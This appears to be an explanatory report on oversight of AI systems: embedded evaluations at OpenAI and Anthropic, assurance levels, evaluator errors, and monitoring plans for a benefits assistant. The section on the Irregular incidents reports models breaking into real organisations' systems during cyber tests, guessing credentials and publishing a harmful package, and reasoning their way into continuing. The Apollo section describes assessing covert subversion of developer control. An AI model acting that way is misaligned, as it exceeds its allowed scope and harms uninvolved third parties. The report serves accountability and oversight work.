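OpenAI had already tried a limited version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal system for monitoring models. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses.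 OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers cannot tell how much is missing or whether it matters. Both evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* notes that they had not meant the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. The pilot was a reasonable trial of giving evaluators access, but it did not test whether outsiders can rely on the published result.

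### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. It said they would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

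| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities, but within that one run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
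| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing, as the newsletter thezvi points out. The newsletter also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The prospect of being bought by a client can bias an evaluator's work far more than a fee could, so a contract should require both sides to disclose acquisition talks.

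Apollo published its terms in the most detail. It will assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control
- strong tests do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable

For its AI safety assessment at OpenAI, Apollo can examine relevant code, datasets and training records and query model checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

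OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. These terms improve on those of the summer pilot, but an outsider would still find it hard to tell a trade secret from an embarrassing fact beside it. An independent lawyer could read both versions and rule on disputed passages, as the benefits lawyer does with disputed test questions.

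Staff interviews are more restricted. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo must also send any follow-up on confidential information through the company. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may well deter employees with bad news from speaking up.

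Apollo also cannot publish something just because an employee said it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can report this only after OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call an attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because the engineer may be mistaken, but confirmation should not usually come from the company under examination. Access to the monitor's logs would let Apollo verify the claim without asking OpenAI's managers.

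### Whether the access matched the pledge

Critics quickly pointed out that these terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an evaluator's team.

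In October, METR wrote that outside evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. It also proposed a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than that proposal.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

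Both descriptions can be true. Apollo and METR will see training records that outsiders rarely see, but an employee can usually talk to a colleague without asking the company first, so the critics are right about the pledge. How much this matters depends on what the evaluator is investigating. METR may not need Slack to find misbehaviour in training-run records, but an evaluator checking whether managers had ignored a warning probably would. thezvi notes that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce's follow-on, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks, comes closest because it will look at how test results inform model release decisions.

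### The dismissed researchers

Even generous interview rights are of little use if employees are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described, but does not say what it was. OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's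 reporting, says OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher.

The researchers dispute this account and say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he had heard a similar complaint about talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). All three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from outside oversight.

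OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute. The disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. The November agreements show that OpenAI did not end outside evaluation, though the restrictions on interviews confirm part of what the researchers feared.

Whichever account is right, other employees now know that contact with an evaluator can lead to dismissal, and they may not know what is allowed. A contract can reduce the damage by listing what staff may not share and protecting good-faith conversations about everything else. It should also let employees contact the evaluator without telling their managers.

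### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic has come closer to such a rule. In October 2026 it announced that METR's staff would get "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. At OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo has to assume that it can't talk to an employee unless the company has approved the conversation.

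Excluding architectures could still hide something important. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned that new architectures might make AI systems harder to understand and control. An evaluator that cannot learn about a model's design may be unable to say whether that warning applies. Anthropic could let a few people see the design on site under a strict confidentiality agreement and publish only their conclusion.

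Anthropic's first embedded partner, announced in mid-September, was the consulting firm Accenture, which also helps another part of Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses. A harsh safety finding could hurt sales of those tools. KPBS found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest. The conflict does not show that Accenture's evaluators will soften their findings, but METR's finding on the same question would deserve more trust because METR has no such sales to protect.

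### Levels of audit assurance

These arrangements differ so much that a reader needs to know how far to trust each result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most capable developers. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions rather than how safe the company is, so a company could do badly in an audit at the highest level.

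At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor has more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks more broadly at risks across the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

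OpenAI's November agreements provide some of the access that AAL-2 requires, such as access to training data and unreleased models. But each covers a narrow set of questions rather than the company as a whole, so they are probably closer to AAL-1. Anthropic's agreement with METR could allow a broader assessment if METR is free to follow a problem from one team to another.

Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and want a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors. They call for standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The 48 authors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, who would gain work and access if developers adopted the scheme. That is a reason to ask whether an audit at each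 level would be worth its cost, but the advice on independence would restrict evaluators as much as developers.

The benefits agency can ask its evaluator to separate what it checked from what it took on trust, even without using a numbered level. "The logs show the same model version in all 300 test conversations" is much stronger evidence than "the integrator told us that it had not changed the model". Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators also state the conditions under which each finding remains valid. The agency's evaluator might list the model version, instructions and filters it tested in the assistant, and state that its findings lapse as soon as the integrator changes any of them.

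## Holding evaluators and other subcontractors to account for their own errors

An evaluator's findings may also be worthless if its own test environment was faulty. The environment is the computers, simulated networks and made-up data that a model works with during a test. An evaluator may use one environment for several developers, so a single mistake can affect them all. This happened in 2026 to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, which all used the evaluation firm Irregular.

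### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, a start-up in Tel Aviv, tests whether unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. In its exercises, a model tries to break into a made-up company on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI switched off some of their usual safeguards for these tests, to measure what the models could do. The instructions for their models stated that there was no internet access, but the connection was open in some tests of models from four companies, and some of the models got into the systems of real organisations.

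OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had entered real systems, at three organisations. Neither Irregular nor the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular then told its other clients.

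| Developer | When its models reached real systems | How it found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From January | It reviewed its own records | 30 July, and September for a fourth case |
| OpenAI | Before 29 July | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

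The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI (2026), and Meta's account comes from Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google told AFP it detected the incidents in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Both statements could be true if Google searched its logs after hearing from Irregular.

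The companies disagree about how much the cases had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces them to "a single evaluation scenario", in which the made-up company happened to share its name with a real website. OpenAI and Google described the same kind of coincidence. But Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. In one, which had nothing to do with a company's name, a model published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems then ran. All the cases involved the open connection, including those that the shared name doesn't explain.

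Nobody outside Irregular knows how many cases there were. In August the firm declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients, as Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). The Record noted that Irregular's later account also gave no total. Adding up the developers' figures would not give the total, because models from different developers attacked the same website.

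### How long it took

Irregular said the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have about a 90% chance of finding no incidents. Trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment would have revealed the open connection at once. Anthropic concedes that checking the connection carefully before the tests, or monitoring during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

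The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught a similar problem much faster. OpenAI reports that AISI started a cyber evaluation on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's earliest known case at Irregular went unnoticed for more than six months. One likely reason for the difference is that AISI expected internet traffic and monitored it, while Irregular and its clients thought there was none.

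AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity, whereas Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. A contract should therefore set separate requirements for detecting a fault and for reporting it.

Public disclosure depended on each developer's judgement. Google confirmed its three cases about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports Google's reasoning that the hacks caused no harm and resembled a "bug bounty", a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three had not. Google did inform them, and says its model stopped by itself each time.

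### Whose error it was

Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) still questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how it authorised tests with reduced safeguards. The senator was right to ask, because a developer that switches off safeguards for a test knows that the environment has to contain whatever the model does.

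The developers and Irregular may also have had different expectations. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and a source told Sabin that the two sides had not fully agreed on test procedures. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, later said that the isolation controls had not been configured and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation of thousands of simulations. Lahav has an interest in citing deadlines that his clients partly control, but such short deadlines do leave little time to check the set-up.

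When an evaluator makes an error, the model may also be at fault. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, mainly because Claude had written that it believed the real systems were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that reading in a later assessment, which found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. After an accident like this, a developer should investigate the environment and the model separately, because blaming the evaluator makes it easy to avoid investigating the model.

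The faulty environment also casts doubt on the test results. A model with an open internet connection might find help online and score too high, or spend hours on the wrong company and score too low. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" (Meta, 2026). The fault came to light two weeks later. A developer in that position has to find out which of its conclusions relied on the affected runs, and it needs records to do so.

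### Run records and notices

In October 2026, the cybersecurity publication SC Media ran an opinion column in which one practitioner proposed three contract terms for buyers of AI evaluations. The column gives no evidence of what the terms would cost or how well they would work.

A dated record of each run would list the environment version, the network policy in effect, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguard settings, whether other clients shared the environment, and where the evaluator keeps the logs.

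The evaluator would have to tell every client whose runs used a defective environment, even if it found the defect while working for someone else. The notice would list the affected runs and their dates, identify the control that failed, and state which evidence the evaluator had not yet examined.

A client could require the evaluator to check whether a known defect affected its past runs and to report the result. The evaluator would not have to reveal anything about its other clients.

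A notice clause would have changed little in the Irregular case, since the firm warned OpenAI within two days of learning about the fault. The long delay came earlier, when nobody knew the connection was open. Ordinary run records might not have helped either, because if staff had copied the network policy from the test plan, every record would have read "no internet access". The evaluator should therefore check the setting by attempting an outside connection at the start of each run and recording whether it failed.

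A reliable record of which runs had internet access would have made the later search for incidents much easier, because Anthropic could have started from a list of those runs. Its first review relied on an AI search of the transcripts and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August, while gathering files for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

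### Tracing the affected runs

In the invented benefits case, the evaluator tested the assistant on 300 questions a month from January to June. In July, while working for another client, it discovers that version 7 of its environment could reach the internet. It then checks, in stages, whether the defect affected the agency's runs.

| Stage | Runs left |
|---|---|
| All runs from January to June | 1,800 |
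| Runs on version 7, used from March to May | 900 |
| Runs where the record shows an open connection (600) or is missing (100) | 700 |
| Runs whose logs show contact with an outside address | 45 |
| Runs in which the assistant emailed a real person | 3 |

The evaluator keeps the 100 runs with missing records in the search, because a missing record doesn't show that the connection was closed. It also has to define the defect broadly enough. If the other client had found the problem in a scenario about housing appeals and the evaluator checked only that scenario, it would miss every affected run about disability benefits. A search based on Irregular's "single evaluation scenario" could have missed some of Anthropic's incidents in the same way.

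Three people have now received emails about claims they never made, and the agency needs someone to explain this to them. The test scores may also be wrong. In April, the assistant got two of 300 questions wrong and passed, but in 20 of its runs it looked up the answer on a public website, which the version for claimants cannot do. The evaluator repeats those 20 questions with the connection closed, using the version of the assistant named in the run records. This time the assistant gets three wrong, which raises its April total from two errors to five. The limit is three, so it should have failed.

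On the graded scale described earlier, which deducts $500 per error, the April bonus falls from $9,000 to $7,500. The integrator should return the $1,500 it did not earn, and the evaluator should pay for repeating the questions. If the integrator has deleted the April version, the agency cannot correct the score and should treat those 20 answers as missing.

The evaluator could do this only because it had kept its logs, so the agency should require it, like the integrator, to keep its records for at least a year.

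### Making it worthwhile to report an error

An evaluator that has to pay for its mistakes has a reason to hide them. Suppose repeating the affected tests would cost it $5,000 and the agency has a 10% chance of discovering a concealed defect. An evaluator that cares only about money will report the defect only if being caught would cost it more than $50,000. The contract can encourage reporting by penalizing concealment more heavily. An evaluator that reports promptly would pay only for the repeat tests, while one that conceals a defect would lose the contract and repay its fees for the affected months.

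These penalties could also threaten an evaluator's independence. A developer that dislikes a critical report could call its findings errors and demand its money back. To prevent this, the contract should limit the penalties to faults an outsider can verify, such as an open connection, a wrong model version or a missing log. The independent lawyer who rules on disputed test questions could rule on these too. Disagreements about how to interpret a model's behaviour should never lead to a penalty.

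### Suppliers of data, ratings and environments

Evaluators and developers buy much of their material from other firms, including training examples, human ratings of model answers, and ready-made test environments. Errors in this material can spread as widely as Irregular's did. If a firm sells the same faulty ratings to three developers, all three may train their models to make the same mistake.

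How a supplier is paid affects how much care it takes. Suppose the evaluator hires a firm to judge whether the assistant's explanations are considerate, and the firm pays its raters 30 cents per answer. A rater who spends a minute on each answer earns $18 an hour, and one who spends 20 seconds earns $54. Piece rates worked for windshield fitters, whose work a buyer can inspect, but a hasty rating looks exactly like a careful one. The multitask model predicts that these raters will rush. This prediction is theoretical, and the size of the effect will vary with the task and with how closely the firm checks the work.

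The evaluator can do the same arithmetic before it signs. A bid of $6,000 for 20,000 ratings comes to 30 cents each, which pays for one minute of a rater's time at $18 an hour, before the firm's overheads and profit. If reading a conversation properly takes three minutes, the firm can't do the job at that price. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were in a similar position.

A firm that earns money only for ratings the buyer accepts will encourage its raters to guess what the buyer expects and to avoid admitting doubt. In NIST's ARIA pilot, raters sometimes couldn't tell whether an application had broken a rule. Such answers are useful because they suggest that the rule or the transcript is unclear, but a firm with an acceptance target would press its raters to answer yes or no.

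One way to detect rushed rating is to use seeded items, which are unmarked items whose correct rating the buyer already knows, and count the mistakes. Suppose careful raters get 5% of these items wrong. A rushed rater who guesses between two options on a third of all items, and is otherwise as accurate, would get 20% wrong. The table below shows how often the check would flag each kind of rater.

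| Seeded items | Flag the rater if | Careful rater flagged | Rushed rater flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (one day) | 4 or more are wrong | 2% | 59% |
| 100 (one week) | 12 or more are wrong | 0.4% | 99% |

A day's results are too few to justify dismissing a rater, but a week's results separate the two kinds of rater well. The check stops working if raters learn to recognise the seeded items, so the buyer has to replace those items regularly. Seeded items also tend to be clear-cut, because the buyer needs to be sure of the answer, so they reveal little about a rater's judgement in difficult cases.

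Double rating covers the difficult cases better. Two people rate the same item separately, and the buyer looks at how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If two raters each mark 5% of answers as inconsiderate, entirely at random, they will still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. A better measure, often called kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

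kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two raters who agree on 95% of these answers have a kappa of (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. That is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, although 95% would look excellent in a supplier's report.

Neither check finds a mistake that everyone shares. If the firm's written guidance tells raters to treat every short answer as rude, two raters can agree perfectly and both be wrong. The evaluator should also have an experienced benefits adviser rate a random sample without seeing the firm's ratings.

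Environments and training data need other checks.

| Supplied | Check before use | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | An expert reworks a random sample | Rare faults, and copies of test questions |
| Human ratings | Seeded items, double rating and an expert sample | Difficult cases outside the sample |
| Test environments | Someone completes the task by the intended route, and an attempt to connect to the outside fails | Faults that appear only late in a long run |

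In two of the incidents involving Irregular that Anthropic describes, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. Checking beforehand that someone could complete the task might have revealed the problem, and a working target might have kept Claude inside the exercise even with the connection open. Made-up names also need rechecking before each use, as Irregular now plans to do, because someone can register a real website under the same name after the environment is built.

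Test questions can end up in training data if one firm supplies both. For example, a firm might use the same staff to write questions for the benefits evaluator and training examples for the developer. The evaluator's contract should require the firm to disclose any such work for the developer and assign different people to the two jobs.

### Where the duties stop

In the benefits case, suppose the developer hires rating firms and evaluators of its own. If one of these evaluators finds a defect, it has to tell the developer, who tells the integrator, who tells the agency. With a limit of two days at each step, the agency could wait six days, during which the assistant would have about 4,000 conversations. The contracts can shorten this delay by requiring whoever finds a serious defect to notify the agency at the same time as its own client.

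A contract can pass a duty to a subcontractor that cannot pay for breaking it. A freelance rater who earns 30 cents an answer cannot compensate a claimant who lost a month's benefit, and a small evaluator may not be able to either. The firm that chose the supplier should therefore remain liable to its own client, as the main contractor does under GSA's final clause. That firm can then decide whether to demand insurance, check the work itself or choose a better supplier. Anthropic has moved in this direction by setting requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

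The people most exposed to these errors may have no contract with anyone. The organisations that the models broke into had not agreed to any test, and two of them learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic told them. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, and none answered. An evaluation contract cannot settle what these organisations are legally owed, but it can specify who must notify them, how soon, and who pays for the repairs. It should also set a deadline for the developer to publish an account of the incident, so that disclosure does not depend on whether a journalist asks.

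## Monitoring the system after the contract is signed

The benefits agency receives incident notices only after somebody has noticed a fault, so it needs its own routine for finding unnoticed faults. It sets a baseline, reads a random sample of live conversations, re-runs held-out tests after each model change, logs incidents and near misses, and follows a fixed series of escalating responses, from a query to suspension.

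Before launch, reviewers could measure a baseline error rate by checking a random sample of the human advisers' answers, using the same rules they will later apply to the assistant. Without this baseline, the agency cannot tell whether an error rate of 0.5% is better or worse than the old service.

A historical baseline can mislead because other things change over the same period. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a generative AI tool for benefits staff in Colorado. Reviewers liked the tool, and results were better than historical figures, but it saved no time compared with a control group. The agency should therefore keep checking its human advisers after launch, so that it has a current baseline.

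### Surveillance plans and the two federal memoranda

In US procurement, a quality assurance surveillance plan sets out what the buyer will check, how, how often, and what happens after a failure. For an office-cleaning contract, the plan might be that an inspector checks five randomly chosen rooms a week and the buyer withholds part of the fee if two are dirty.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House budget office's guidance on buying AI (M-25-22), says that agencies are "strongly encouraged" to use these plans and similar techniques. Ho and colleagues describe the guidance more strongly, as calling for the plans. They also cite a rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation that requires a plan for some service contracts and lets either the agency or the vendor write it. Having the vendor write the plan saves the agency work,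 but the vendor can leave out checks it would fail. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that the government has been rewriting the regulation since April 2025, so a buyer should check the current text.

M-25-22 is firmer about contract terms, which must let the agency monitor performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use test data it has defined. The vendor should not have access to that data, which should be as close as possible to real use. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but must then monitor them closely and, where practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. The memorandum only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one falls short. Where practicable, agencies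 should also decide in advance what would lead them to stop using a system.

A companion memorandum from OMB, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. For these uses, agencies must keep testing after launch and have people review the system periodically, where feasible. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system or in how people use it. An agency that does not follow the memorandum's minimum practices must safely stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

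These duties depend heavily on how an agency classifies its system. M-25-21 presumes that AI controlling access to federal benefits is high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption by showing that the output is not a principal basis for its decisions. If the benefits agency were a US federal agency, it would be safer to treat the assistant as high-impact. The agency could argue that the assistant only gives advice and that staff decide every claim, but a claimant who is wrongly told that she does not qualify may never file a claim for staff to decide.

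Neither memorandum's monitoring rules set a sample size or an acceptable error rate, so the agency has to choose both.

### A plan for the benefits assistant

The plan below counts a conversation as a failure if it contains an error that could cost the claimant money. This is narrower than the earlier count of all wrong answers. The agency accepts a failure rate of 0.5%.

| What the agency checks | Method | How often | Alarm |
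|---|---|---|---|
| Costly errors in live advice | Advisers read 600 conversations that the agency draws at random | Monthly | 7 or more failures |
| Accuracy under fixed conditions | The evaluator asks 300 new questions | Monthly and after each model change | More than 3 wrong answers |
| Leaks | Software searches every conversation for details that do not belong to the logged-in claimant | Daily | Any confirmed leak |
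| Help for people who write in a second language | Advisers read 200 extra conversations from this group | Quarterly | A failure rate clearly above other claimants' |
| Incidents and near misses | Agency staff classify every report | Weekly | Any serious incident, or twice the usual number of near misses |
| Undisclosed changes | Staff compare the model versions in the records with the integrator's change log | Monthly | Any mismatch |

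The extra conversations are needed because a random sample contains few people from a small group. If 5% of claimants write in a second language, a sample of 600 conversations will include only about 30 with them. Even if none of those 30 contains a failure, the failure rate for the group could still be nearly 10%.

An alarm from the monthly reading starts a fixed sequence:

1. **Query.** The integrator has five working days to explain the failures, and the agency reads another 600 conversations from the same month.
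2. **Formal notice.** If the second sample also has seven or more failures, the contract's repair period begins.
3. **Restriction.** If any sample has 13 or more failures, the agency turns off the affected topic or returns to the previous version while it investigates.
4. **Suspension.** The agency suspends the assistant if failures continue after the repair period, or at once if restriction would not protect claimants.

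Setting the steps in advance makes it harder for a manager who likes the assistant to explain away a month of bad results. It also assures the integrator that one unlucky sample will not end its contract.

### How much 600 conversations can show

Suppose the agency wants to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. At 20,000 conversations a month, that would mean about 300 failures a month instead of 100. Seven or more failures in 600 conversations trigger an alarm, and the formula used earlier for pass marks gives the chance of this happening.

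| True failure rate | Average failures in 600 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 3% |
| 1% | 6 | 39% |
| 1.5% | 9 | 80% |
| 2% | 12 | 96% |

An alarm at six failures would catch the 1.5% rate 89% of the time but give a false alarm in 8% of good months. An alarm at eight would cut false alarms to 1% but catch the 1.5% rate only 68% of the time. Seven is a reasonable compromise. The agency can improve both figures only by reading more conversations. With 1,200 conversations and an alarm at 12 failures, it would catch the 1.5% rate about 95% of the time and get a false alarm in about 2% of good months. At ten minutes a conversation, this would double the reading from 100 to 200 hours a month.

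Even if the true rate stays at 0.5% all year, the agency has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, which is why the first step of the ladder is only a query. A second sample reduces undeserved formal notices to about one in 900 months, but it also slows detection. If the true rate is 1.5%, the agency has about a 63% chance of issuing a formal notice in a given month and about an 86% chance of issuing at least one in two months.

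A monthly sample is also less likely to catch a problem when the model changes late in the month. Suppose the integrator switches models on the 20th of a 30-day month and the failure rate jumps from 0.5% to 1.5%. The month's average is then only about 0.83%, and the monthly sample has about a 24% chance of setting off the alarm. If the agency draws 600 conversations from the week after the switch, the chance is back to 80%. The agency should draw this sample after every model change, in addition to running the held-out test, because the test can miss problems that arise only with real claimants.

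A sample of 600 is far too small to find rare leaks, so the plan is to search every conversation with software. The software will miss leaks in forms nobody programmed it to recognise, so staff also need to plant made-up details in test conversations and check that the software finds them.

### When the reviewers are wrong

The figures above are for reviewers who recognise every failure and never report a false one. If reviewers instead miss a fifth of real failures, the alarm catches a true failure rate of 1.5% about 58% of the time, down from 80%.

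Now suppose they also wrongly mark one good conversation in 200 as a failure. Good conversations are so common that even this low error rate adds about three false failures to each sample of 600. The chance of a false alarm rises from 3% to about 30%.

A second adviser can easily remove false failures by re-reading every conversation that the first one marked, usually fewer than 15 a month. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among nearly 600 unmarked conversations. If the sample contains nine real failures and reviewers miss two, re-reading 100 of the unmarked conversations would probably find neither.

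Seeded items, the check described earlier for hired raters, work better for this. Suppose the agency plants 20 conversations with known errors each month, and reviewers find 96 of the 120 planted over six months. The reviewers are missing about a fifth of the errors, and the agency can retrain them or lower the alarm threshold. Reviewers should also work out the right answer from the benefit rules before reading the assistant's reply, since a fluent wrong answer can persuade a tired reader.

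### Privacy limits on reading live use

Claimants tell the assistant about illnesses, debts and violent partners, so the agency has to weigh the intrusion of reading their conversations against the chance of finding bad advice. It can limit who reads them, log every access and delete the copies once the time for appeals has passed. M-25-22 allows vendors to collect agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it, and bars them from using non-public data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

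Removing names and addresses helps, but the remaining details can still identify someone in a small town. If the agency removes more, reviewers may be unable to do their job, because an adviser cannot tell whether the assistant got a disability payment right without knowing about the disability. One compromise is to have software remove direct identifiers and let a few trained advisers see the rest.

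Letting claimants refuse to have their conversations read is fairer to them, but it can bias the sample. Suppose 10% refuse, many because their situation is sensitive and complicated, and the assistant fails them 5% of the time and everyone else 0.5% of the time. The true overall failure rate is 0.95%, but the rate in the sample will be about 0.5%. The agency should at least record how many people refuse and on which topics, and compare confirmed appeals in the two groups.

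### Why incident counts mislead

An incident log helps the agency find particular faults, but it is a poor measure of trends because the share of incidents that people report can change. Suppose the assistant gives 100 claimants costly advice in January and 20 of them report it. In spring the agency adds a "report a problem" button. In June the assistant gives 50 claimants costly advice and 30 of them report it. Reports have risen by half, even though half as many people were harmed. An integrator that has to pay for each reported incident would also have good reason to oppose adding the button.

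Agency staff, not the integrator, should decide what counts as an incident, and they should classify each report from the original words of the complaint. An integrator can move wrong advice into "general complaints", as in the earlier example, and may do so honestly if the categories are vague. Staff should also file each report under the date of the advice, because an appeal can take six months. Otherwise, a bad model update in January looks like a problem in July, when the assistant may be running on a different model.

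Serious harms may be too rare to appear during the contract. If a fault exposes one claimant's address in every million conversations, and the assistant handles 480,000 conversations in a two-year contract, there is about a 62% chance that the fault never shows. The agency therefore cannot tell from two years without leaks whether an integrator is safe or lucky.

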